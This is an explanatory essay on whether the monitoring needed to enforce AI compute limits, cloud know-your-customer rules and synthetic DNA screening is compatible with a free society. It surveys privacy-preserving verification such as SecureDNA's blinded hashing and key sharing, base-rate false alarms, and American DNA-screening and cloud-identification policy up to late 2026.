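# The surveillance objection to safety rules: AI chips, cloud computing and DNA synthesis

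## The argument and what it has to show

The surveillance objection is the argument that governments should reject a safety rule because enforcing it would require monitoring that a free society should not accept. People have raised it against limits on training large AI models, requirements that cloud companies verify their customers, tracking of advanced chips, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Someone making this objection can accept that the danger is real and that the rule would reduce it, but still reject the rule because of what enforcing it would do to everyone else. This distinguishes it from the objections that a rule costs too much or that the danger is imaginary.

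An exchange from 2023 is typical of the argument. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models bigger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI and others proposed licences for the most powerful models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that malicious developers would train without a licence. Governments would then have to monitor data centres and, as training got cheaper, adopt "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". As evidence of falling costs, they cited a 44-fold drop between 2012 and 2019 in the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard. They also pointed to Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the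 day, which had needed fewer than 400 chips for two months, at a cost they put below $1 million. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Pause For Thought* that once people can train an advanced AI on any computer, a government must restrict all computing or accept that AI will happen.

Supporters of limits deny that enforcing them requires mass surveillance. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay proposing a hard cap on the computation that goes into any one model, argues that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to make "privacy-shattering surveillance" unnecessary. The dispute resumed in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, one of several proposals for a worldwide limit. Critics called it a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* with a list of the places that inspectors would visit: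 chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government that same month for tools to slow AI down if necessary.

### What there is to monitor

Compute means computing power, both the hardware and the number of operations it performs. The unit for counting operations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

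Regulators have used the size of the training run as a rough sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the two best-known thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶. A run of that size is hard to hide because it needs so many chips for so long. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that costs up to $40,000, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At half that speed, a single chip would need some 6,300 years to reach 10²⁶, and 10,000 chips would need about 230 days.

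A monitor can learn two kinds of information about such a run, usage data and content. Usage data are facts about the activity, such as who rented how many chips, of what type, and when. Content is the material being processed or produced, such as the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a user's messages, or the sequence in a DNA order. Cloud companies already hold a lot of usage data. Heim and his co-authors point out that these data can help distinguish training from inference, because inference needs constant internet traffic with users, while training usually reads locally stored data.

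But usage data don't show whether a customer is training a dangerous model or a harmless one of the same size. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, warns that if a government ordered a cloud company to find out, the company might have to inspect its customers' content. She compares such a demand to the older fight over encryption backdoors, in which the American government's Clipper chip was the most famous case.

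### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the objection runs:

1. The rule works only if someone detects violations.
2. Detecting violations requires monitoring.
3. That monitoring is intolerable.
4. So governments should reject the rule.

The first step needs a qualification, because many companies obey a law without anyone watching them, and a rule that catches most large violators may be worth having even if it misses some. How much detection is enough depends on the harm. If a single hidden violation could cause a catastrophe, the monitoring has to be nearly complete, so the danger that motivates the rule also strengthens the objection to it.

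The argument is weakest between its second step and its third. "Requires monitoring" means that some kind of monitoring is necessary, while "that monitoring" refers to one particular kind. For the conclusion to follow, the objector has to show that *every* design that detects violations well enough is intolerable, so a single workable and tolerable design refutes the argument as it stands. A description of officials reading everyone's files shows only that one design is intolerable, and probably the worst one.

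It does so only if somebody builds it, though. In *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, a critic of AI controls supposes that a government could watch everything and still preserve privacy, then asks how likely it would be to choose to. The AI researcher Nora Belrose makes the same distinction in *AI pause will likely backfire*, between a pause imposed by magic and one that existing governments would enact. So a defender of the rule has to show that a tolerable design exists, and that governments would adopt it and keep it unchanged.

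Even a small chance of ending up with the intrusive design can greatly increase the expected loss of liberty. Suppose, for illustration, that the private design reduces liberty by 1 unit and the intrusive one by 100, and that the private design has a 90% chance of being adopted and surviving. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 units, about eleven times the loss under the private design. An objector can therefore accept that the private design would work and still have a case. But that case is a forecast about governments, and it needs more evidence than the general claim that governments abuse powers, which applies to every inspection regime, including many that the same objector accepts.

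Alexander's evidence on this point is the American regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and this has not turned the world into a panopticon. The comparison supports him on factories but is less reassuring about individuals, because the rules, by his own account, have pharmacists enter every sale to a customer in a database that any doctor in the state can open.

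The third step also leaves out a comparison with what would happen without the rule. The claim that monitoring is intolerable in itself is separate from the claim that it is worse than the alternative. When a critic attacked Plan A's surveillance in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors replied that nearly every alternative was worse, because under those alternatives fewer companies and countries would hold advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did with it. The same author conceded that the United States and China might begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version.

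### Four complaints and the questions they raise

Some people who call monitoring intolerable object that the monitors would see too much. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* interprets Plan A as letting governments read nearly all inference as plain text, through optical taps on data-centre equipment. It argues that this would amount to access to almost everything if most business and politics comes to run through AI.

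Another concern is that the system covers too many people, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear in their reply. Some estimates support this fear and others count against it. In the magazine Asterisk in 2023, Avital Balwit estimated that training GPT-3, a 2020 model, would take the computing power of about 10,000 laptops for a month, or of 600,000 volunteers' laptops for one night, though nobody could then make such a set-up work. Three years later, Alexander put the largest successful training run on scattered machines at about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and cited Plan A's estimate that training a leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers.

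How many people the rule covers depends on where the danger lies. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, falling costs will bring more and more people under the rule. If it lies with whichever models are the most advanced at the time, then, as Heim and colleagues argue, the developers to watch will remain few as long as more compute keeps producing better models. Some proposals already cover private owners. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts a ban on individuals owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s.

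The data may also end up with the wrong party. A company may be content for its cloud provider to know how many chips it rents, but alarmed if a ministry or a rival's government knows too. Each extra holder is another place from which the data can leak. Some objectors care less about leaks than about power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, opposes "model licensing & surveillance" because he expects it to concentrate power in few hands.

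The last complaint is about scope expansion, which means later using a monitoring system on more people or for new purposes. Plan A includes a promise that AI companies will not store what some consumers type. The plan's critic calls this promise "a completely detachable part" and expects governments to drop it, because the plan sets no penalty for doing so.

These complaints raise four questions about any monitoring scheme: what the monitors see, how many people they watch, who they are, and what prevents other uses of the scheme. A good answer to one can leave the others open, which partly explains why people talked past each other in 2026. Alexander's list of factories and data centres is a strong answer about how many people the inspectors would deal with, but his critics mostly asked what a government could read once the equipment was in place, and what would stop it.

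Whose secrets are at stake also matters. Individuals object because they want to protect their privacy and freedom. Firms object because inspectors might take trade secrets; Balwit notes that the details of a training run are an AI company's most sensitive intellectual property. States object because inspection can become espionage. A firm may accept strict confidentiality or compensation, and a state can refuse to sign the treaty. Individuals have neither option, so evidence that a scheme protects trade secrets does little to show that it protects them.

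Most customers who buy large amounts of AI compute directly are organisations, and Heim and his co-authors expect identity checks limited to these customers to impose "almost no privacy burdens on consumers". That holds as long as the checks cover only usage data. A company's content can include its users' conversations, so an inspector who reads it may also be inspecting those users.

### Checking without looking

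A privacy-preserving design is a way of checking compliance that reveals little beyond whether someone kept the rule. Garfinkel (2018), in *The future of surveillance*, gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer without a dog must either open a bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a perfectly accurate dog, the officer learns only whether the bag contains a bomb.

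Several technical tools are meant to achieve the same result. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell this protection to cloud customers as "confidential computing". A regulator's checking program could run inside such an environment, examine secret data and release only a yes or a no. Both sides would then have to trust the chip's maker.

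Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is or what software it ran. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip unaltered. Attestation can replace a visit by an inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to check where AI chips are. Inspectors can visit, which could start immediately but requires access to the building, or the chips can attest to their location remotely.

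A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a reader has found one small figure in a crowded picture. The reader covers the page with a much larger sheet of card and shows the figure through a small hole in it. An onlooker can see that the reader has found the figure, but not where it is on the page. Cryptographers achieve the same effect with calculations. Garfinkel describes work by Joshua Kroll in which an agency uses such proofs to show the public that it is still following an approved procedure, without publishing the procedure. Such proofs can therefore be used to check the monitors too.

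Related methods let police search records without collecting them. Investigators looking for a robber who telephoned near three banks have traditionally gathered tens of thousands of people's phone records from the nearby towers. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper showing how to extract only the names that appear in the records from all three places.

All these tools mainly affect what the monitors see. They have much less effect on who else may come under the system later, and a proof about one computation gives no information about chips in a building that nobody declared. Some of the designs for AI are also unfinished. Balwit describes a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which chips save occasional snapshots of a training run for regulators to compare with what the developer declared. As the critic in *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* points out, Shavit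 presented the scheme as a set of open problems.

### False alarms

Real detection dogs make mistakes, and when violations are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000,000 cloud customers are breaking a rule, and that a test catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. This is a good test, but it flags about 1,000 compliant customers along with 9 or 10 violators, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 105,000 compliant customers.

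An official cannot tell from an alarm alone whether the customer is a violator or innocent. Ignoring the alarms lets the violators go, and acting on them at once punishes a thousand innocent people. So the official asks for more information, and if the first test used only usage data, the next step is likely to be examining content. When Garfinkel's dog barks, the officer opens the bag. If the dog were as accurate as this test, the officer would open about 1,000 harmless bags to find 9 or 10 bombs. Any honest account of what the monitors see should include those searches. Automation helps in one respect, as Garfinkel observes, because people can measure a program's error rate and argue about whether it is too high, which is hard to do for one police officer's hunches.

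A second test can reduce the number of flagged customers before anyone inspects their work. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 9 violators and 1 innocent customer remain flagged. That independence is hard to achieve, because lawful work that one test flags by mistake will often be flagged by the other.

The other remedy is to test fewer customers. If all 10 violators are among the 1,000 largest customers, testing only those customers still catches 9 or 10 violators and raises about one false alarm. Proposals to monitor only the biggest buyers of compute rely on this reasoning. The approach fails if a violator spreads the work over many small accounts. To catch that violator, the cloud company would have to learn enough about its small customers to tell which accounts belong to the same person.

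## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order began checking their orders years before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. A laboratory sends the company a DNA sequence, and the company makes and ships the molecule. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but the same service could supply part of a dangerous virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace American screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private developers wrote the first screening software a few years later.

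To screen an order, a company compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks that the customer is a legitimate user. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, do both voluntarily. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, put the consortium's share of the world's DNA synthesis at about 80%.

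Usage data reveal a good deal about a large AI training run but are nearly useless for screening DNA orders. A harmless gene and a dangerous one can have the same length and price, so screeners have to examine the sequence itself. Customers have good reason to mind this, because an unreleased sequence may be the whole value of a product. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report from the American think tank IFP, notes that a successful vaccine candidate may have a market worth billions of dollars.

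The people who keep the list also need to keep part of it secret. The genomes of most known pathogens are public, but a few newly discovered threats are not yet widely known, and publishing them on a list of dangers would draw attention to them. Screening is difficult because it has to protect both the list and the orders, so companies can't simply download the list and check orders on their own computers, or send their orders to whoever holds it.

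### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

SecureDNA is a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. Its designers, a group of biologists and cryptographers, wanted DNA companies to be able to check orders against a list of hazardous sequences without seeing the list or revealing the orders to its keepers.

Software at the DNA company first cuts the order into short overlapping windows of 30 and 42 nucleotides. An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 971 of the 30-nucleotide windows. The software also makes windows of 20 amino acids from the proteins that the DNA could encode. The hazard list consists of windows of the same sizes from dangerous organisms and toxins, together with predicted variants. The software then searches for exact matches between the order's windows and those on the list.

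Hashing two secret sets before comparing them does not keep short windows of DNA secret. A hash is a function that always turns the same input into the same output and is impractical to run backwards, but anyone can hash every possible short window and look for matches. There are 4³⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible windows of 30 nucleotides, so a machine testing a trillion a second would get through them in about 13 days. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this only if neither the company nor the list's keeper has the key, since whoever has it can still test guesses.

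SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, the keyserver, which has to apply it to windows that its operator must not see. In a standard method, the company converts a window into a number *h*, picks a random number *r*, and sends *hʳ* to the keyserver. Cryptographers call this "blinding" the window. The keyserver raises *hʳ* to its secret power *k* and returns *hʳᵏ*. The company then takes the *r*-th root to get *hᵏ*, the keyed hash of the window. These steps use a special arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the exponent from the result. The keyserver's operator sees only a random-looking number, and the company never finds out *k*.

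A single keyserver would still be a weak point, because its operator could use *k* to test guesses. SecureDNA splits the key among several servers using Shamir secret sharing. As a small example, suppose the key is 7, and take the curve *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*², which has height 7 at *x* = 0. Five servers each receive one point on the curve, at *x* = 1 to 5, where the heights are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine a parabola, so any three servers can recover the key. The first three can calculate it as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points give no information about the key, because for every possible key some parabola passes through both points.

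In normal operation, the servers don't reveal their points even to each other. Each server raises the blinded window to the power of its point, and the company combines the replies. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the result is the same as if one server had applied the whole key. Baum and colleagues illustrate an arrangement in which any three of five servers are enough, so screening continues if two go offline.

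Finally, the company sends the finished hashes to a database server, which holds the hazard list hashed with the same key. The server returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", along with a signed, time-stamped statement that a certain number of windows were checked against a particular version of the list. The company can later show this statement to an inspector or a court as evidence that it screened the order.

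The prototype cost only about $8,000 a year to run and could screen 10 billion base pairs (positions in double-stranded DNA) in that time. It answered a typical query faster than most web pages load.

### Who can see what

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The full order and the result | The hazard list and the key |
| Keyserver operators | Blinded windows | The order, the finished hashes and the list |
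| Database operator | Hashed windows, the order's length, any matches, and possibly whether two orders overlap | The sequence of an order with no matches, and the unhashed list |

The table assumes that nobody cheats. It also shows the limits of the promise, because the company that makes the DNA must read the whole order to make it. SecureDNA offers mail-order customers only the assurance that screening won't let anyone else read their orders.

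To break that promise, the operators of three of the five servers would have to combine their shares of the key. They could then hash every possible window and compare the results with the hashes that reach the database, which would expose both the orders and the list. They would also have to act quickly, because the servers replace their shares regularly, every two weeks in Baum and colleagues' example, and old shares don't work with new ones. An intruder who broke into all five servers over time, but never into three between replacements, would not get the key.

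The mathematics can't ensure that the operators are independent. A government with legal power over three of them could order them to cooperate, so it matters who they are and where they are based. In the tests that Baum and colleagues report, SecureDNA ran the keyservers itself on rented Amazon machines. The most thorough outside review is *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, by Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues. They describe the live system as a network of independent authorities but report that the SecureDNA Foundation generates the key and issues the certificates on which all the others depend, so customers still have to trust the foundation.

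Secrecy also makes it harder to see what is on the list. Baum and colleagues designed the system so that a scientist could add a new threat without the server operators, or even the other contributors, learning what it was. That protects information about the threat, but it would also hide an entry unrelated to biological danger, such as a sequence that a government or company wanted to keep from rivals. Critics of Apple's plan to match users' photos against a blinded list had a similar worry. In the version that Baum and colleagues tested, every entry came from a publicly known hazard, and a refused customer could see which one the order had matched. If secret entries are added, some customers will have to accept a refusal without that explanation.

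### The test on real orders

Baum and colleagues tested how often the system would interfere with ordinary research by running it on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The orders, which the team received in anonymised form, totalled about 67 million base pairs, of which about 61 million were for biological research and 6 million were for experiments in storing computer data as DNA.

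SecureDNA flagged 0.91% of the sequences and denied 0.41%. It flagged so few partly because the team had already removed from its list the many short stretches of DNA that dangerous organisms share with harmless ones. Without that step, about 4% of the sequences would have matched something on the list, and nearly two-thirds of those matches would have been meaningless.

The team then checked the matches by hand and found no random false alarms. None of the data-storage sequences triggered a match, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. This is strong evidence that a 30-nucleotide window is long enough to avoid chance matches, though the system's own designers produced it, using company data that outsiders can't freely inspect.

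"False alarm" here means an alarm about harmless DNA, but customers care about alarms over harmless *people*. The sequences came from real orders, and if all the customers were legitimate researchers, as seems likely, all of the roughly 600 denials were of innocent people's orders. A perfect sequence test would not change that, because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same gene. Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive an initial denial. People could review that many, but somebody might still have to ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for in up to 36,500 cases a year.

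### What an outside review found

Sherman and colleagues presented their review in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference. They examined the software and built a formal model of how its parts exchange messages, then used a program to search the model for logical flaws. They did not review the cryptography, and none of the flaws they found required breaking it.

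The main weakness Sherman and colleagues found was in authentication. SecureDNA's designers intended both sides of a connection to prove their identity, but only one side did so reliably, and the servers could not be sure who was contacting them. This weakened one of the protections that keep the hazard list secret. The flaw was serious, but exploiting it required a server that was already malicious or compromised. Sherman and colleagues reported it privately to the SecureDNA team and designed a replacement, which the team adopted in version 1.1.0.

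Sherman and colleagues also found that the software did not link some messages strongly enough. The system as built did not allow the circumstances in which this weakness would matter, but they recommended stronger links in case a later version did.

The review found that the system protects customers' orders better than it protects the list. Sherman and colleagues concluded that if the standard encryption on the system's connections failed completely, orders would stay secret but the system's other three security goals would fail. The SecureDNA team also seems to give orders priority over the list. When the reviewers described the threat to the list, the team replied that keeping it secret was not very important, because most known hazards are already public. The reviewers disagreed, and pointed out that much simpler designs would be possible if the list did not have to be secret.

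Those simpler designs deserve more attention. With a public list, a DNA company could screen every order on its own premises, and customers would not have to trust any keyservers. The argument for the complicated system therefore depends on the value of hiding the minority of entries that are not widely known and which variants of known hazards the list includes. Someone who thinks that value is small should prefer a public list on privacy grounds.

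The review also found some monitoring that the designers had not described. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that it relies partly on unpublished software that automatically flags unusual behaviour. Baum and colleagues do say that the system records how many matches each certificate holder's orders produce. So the operators can't read a harmless order, but they do monitor how the DNA companies and machines connected to the system behave.

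### What the cryptography leaves out

Blinding hides sequences, but customer screening still requires information about the people ordering them. A know-your-customer rule requires a seller to verify who its customers are, keep records and sometimes report them. A DNA company following such a rule collects names and institutions, and sometimes the purpose of the work. IFP proposes tiered checks. Every customer's identity would be recorded and checked against government watch lists, but only those who wanted to make sequences of concern would have to explain the intended use and get permission from a biosafety authority. This would limit the most intrusive questions to a small group.

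Researchers with permission to work on dangerous organisms need a way to order DNA that screening would otherwise deny them. SecureDNA lets them attach an "exemption token", a digital permit listing the hazards their laboratory may handle. A biosafety officer at their institution signs the token, using authority delegated by the foundation through a national agency. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine, for example, could get a token for strains of bird flu. Each time someone uses a token to order a listed hazard, the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact receive a notice. The scheme gives the most privacy to people ordering harmless DNA and much less to licensed researchers, who leave a record of every hazardous order. That seems reasonable, since those researchers have already accepted supervision as a condition of their work.

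A person reviews flagged orders that have no token. For companies that sell DNA by mail, SecureDNA's result is only advisory, and the company decides what to do. Staff may look at the sequence, question the customer, or call the customer's biosafety office to ask whether the work is authorised. This review corresponds to the bag search after the dog barks in Garfinkel's example, and no cryptographic design removes the need for it.

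When a customer buys from several suppliers, each company sees only its own orders, so none can tell what the purchases add up to. Finding out would require combining competing companies' information about the customer, which a customer with trade secrets would like least. Blinded matching might allow the comparison without pooling the orders themselves, and SecureDNA's database may already make it possible to detect when two orders share windows. But detecting such links is also a form of monitoring, and a system built to find them would reveal more about harmless customers than one that checks each order alone.

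Other proposals would also widen the monitoring. Baum and colleagues expect AI tools for designing new proteins to make list-based screening gradually less effective. They suggest offering such tools only through online services that log hazardous designs, which would extend the monitoring from buying DNA to designing it. They also suggest keeping hashed records of past orders and dividing the keys among trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then check old orders against newly recognised hazards without anyone having stored a readable archive.

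### Machines in private laboratories

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. IFP describes a device about the size of a small fridge. Its example, DNA Script's machine, cost $292,000 and made strands of up to 120 nucleotides. Forecasters whom IFP consulted in 2024 expected a machine able to make DNA 5,000 base pairs long around September 2028. Their median forecast was that only 54 of these would be sold worldwide by 2030, though the forecasters were very unsure of the number.

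Part of the appeal of benchtop DNA synthesizers is privacy, since no outside company has to see the sequence. Screening them therefore means putting a check inside equipment that the customer owns. If SecureDNA denies a synthesis request on a benchtop machine, that decision is final.

The check can run entirely on the machine or through a remote server. Supporters of on-device screening argue that a connected machine can be hacked and leak its owner's sequences, and some laboratories keep their equipment off the internet. IFP replies that a disconnected machine can't easily receive updates about new hazards, and that nobody would notice if someone repeatedly tried to make dangerous DNA on it. An on-device list of hazards would also give customers sensitive information, and the American health department says in its guidance that owners must not be able to extract it.

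Laboratories that insist on isolation can keep the synthesis machine offline and still have their orders screened. Staff submit the order to the screening server from another computer and receive a digital permit on a small hardware key, which they carry to the machine. The machine makes only the sequence on the permit. IFP reports that SecureDNA has already built this system for benchtop devices. Combined with blinding, it gives the customer more privacy than mail order does, because no outsider reads the sequence.

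Controls on DNA synthesis machines tend to lead to other controls. The health department's guidance also recommends logging what each machine makes and tracking machines when they change hands. IFP would go further and track the chemicals the machines use through every sale, as American law does for prescription drugs. With a few dozen expensive machines, these rules would affect hardly anyone. If the machines became cheap and common, the rules would apply to many small laboratories. Critics of AI rules fear a similar expansion when training gets cheaper.

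### The law in December 2026

American rules began as guidance and have grown stricter. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under which recipients of federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers were to check each 200-nucleotide window of an order and could choose their own software. An executive order of May 5, 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

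The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The fullest account of it is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved. Benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

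The changes that matter most for customers' privacy are in reporting and record-keeping. The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new policy, the screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST has not yet set the timing of these reports, and depending on its decision, the FBI may hear about an order before anyone has asked the customer to explain it. If a screener flagged orders at the rate that Baum and colleagues estimate for denials, most of those reports would concern legitimate researchers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-training company, suppliers must also keep screening records, including their exchanges with customers, for at least eight years. The earlier minimum was three years, or eight where that caused no undue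 burden.

A blinded screener could still meet the duty to report, since SecureDNA's database can identify which public hazard an order matched. But encryption no longer protects a customer's privacy once the order has been reported to the police. The policy therefore allows private screening but gives the government more information about the orders that are flagged.

Most of the complaints that followed were that the policy covers too little. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*, relays the views of three American specialists, none of whom is reported as calling the checks too intrusive. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomed the policy but regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies to new benchtop machines but not to those already in use, and that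 it encourages trade-in schemes without requiring them. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part.

Bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers. The Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January, but neither it nor a House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law by December. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by a legislation tracker, the Senate bill would make suppliers screen orders, verify identities and submit to audits, with fines of up to $750,000. It would also make them support "privacy‑preserving split‑order detection", which means looking for orders divided among suppliers without exposing the customers' sequences. At least one bill therefore makes the privacy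 of orders a design requirement. However, in a press release from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, Klobuchar says that companies should know who their customers are and "how they will use genetic material", which would require customers to disclose more.

Several large DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, have endorsed the Senate bill, although their customers' secrets are at stake. They have a commercial reason, because a company that screens carefully now competes with others that save money by not doing so. Their support suggests that unequal costs have been a bigger obstacle than privacy in this industry, though it is weaker evidence about what customers think.

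*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand among the places where screening has become central to biosecurity policy, while many suppliers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal obligation in the EU. The United Kingdom issued guidance in October 2024. IFP found that the British advice on benchtop machines is close to the American version and differs mainly in citing British laws, including the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation.

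The European and British versions of that regulation give customers some protection against excessive collection or later misuse of their personal details. They do little to protect a company worried about an unpublished vaccine sequence, because the sequence is not information about a person. In Europe, as in America, the company has to rely on contracts, trade-secret law and the design of the screening system.

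American rules may also reach buyers and sellers abroad before their own governments act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that making screening a condition of selling to the American market could spread it worldwide without a treaty. Baum and colleagues think members of the Biological Weapons Convention may already have a duty to require screening. If it spreads through the market instead, foreign customers' orders could be subject to American screening and record-keeping standards that their own legislatures never debated.

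## Identifying the customers of cloud computing

A DNA synthesis company has to read an order to fill it, but a cloud company can serve a customer without finding out what the customer is doing. It rents out processors, storage and network connections, and the customer installs the software. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service. For a small server, the seller may ask for little more than an e-mail address and a payment card. The American government first tried to make sellers identify their customers because of hackers, and added AI to the plan almost three years later.

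### An order aimed at hackers

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could get records through legal process. The order required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders. The companies would record each customer's name, address, telephone number, e-mail address, and means and source of payment. They would also record the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) used to access the account, with the date and time of each use.

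Most of this is ordinary billing information, but the connection log is more revealing because it shows roughly where a customer was at each login. Suppose a dissident abroad rents an American server to get around her government's internet filters. Anyone who stole the file containing her name, telephone number and connection history could use it to find her.

Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021 but took more than two years to propose a rule. Meanwhile, researchers became interested in cloud customers for another reason.

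### Identifying only the largest buyers

In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the know-your-customer rule from banking but wanted to apply it only to customers buying enough compute to train the most advanced models. Cloud companies would also report high-risk customers to the government.

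Egan and Heim wanted the government to set the threshold with the industry's help and to keep revising it, so that it would cover frontier models without affecting other developers. They also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time, whereas a chip company has little power over how a buyer uses a chip once it has shipped.

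The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in that month's executive order on AI suggests how few customers such a scheme could affect. Reaching it with 10,000 rented H100s would cost about $110 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. No customer would spend that much by accident, and a cloud company would probably want to know who was paying anyway.

A customer might try to stay below the threshold by opening many accounts. But the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so the customer would want them close together on a fast network. The cloud company can see that traffic between accounts without reading its contents. Splitting a run among several competing cloud companies would be harder to detect, though it would slow the training.

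A larger gap is that the scheme doesn't cover developers that don't rent computing power. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so there is no outside seller to identify it. Other rules would have to cover such companies.

Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, told Commerce to expand the rule it was already preparing under Trump's order. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce settled on its own definition, the rule would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a large, fast cluster in one data centre. The scheme's purpose had grown from catching hackers to watching AI developers before any customer had been checked under it. Biden's order made this change openly, and the proposal still had to go out for public comment, but it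 is the kind of expansion that critics of monitoring fear.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024 and accepted comments for three months. The proposal would have required every American provider of infrastructure as a service to write and follow a customer identification programme that collected the details listed in Trump's order. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify the people who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. They would also have certified their programmes to Commerce each year and made sure that foreign companies reselling their services ran similar ones.

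The proposal had no minimum size, so a person renting a few dollars' worth of server space would have gone through the same programme as a company renting thousands of AI chips. It covered any service that gave customers processing, storage or networks for running software of their choice, including free trials. Commerce interpreted this broadly to include content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for other people.

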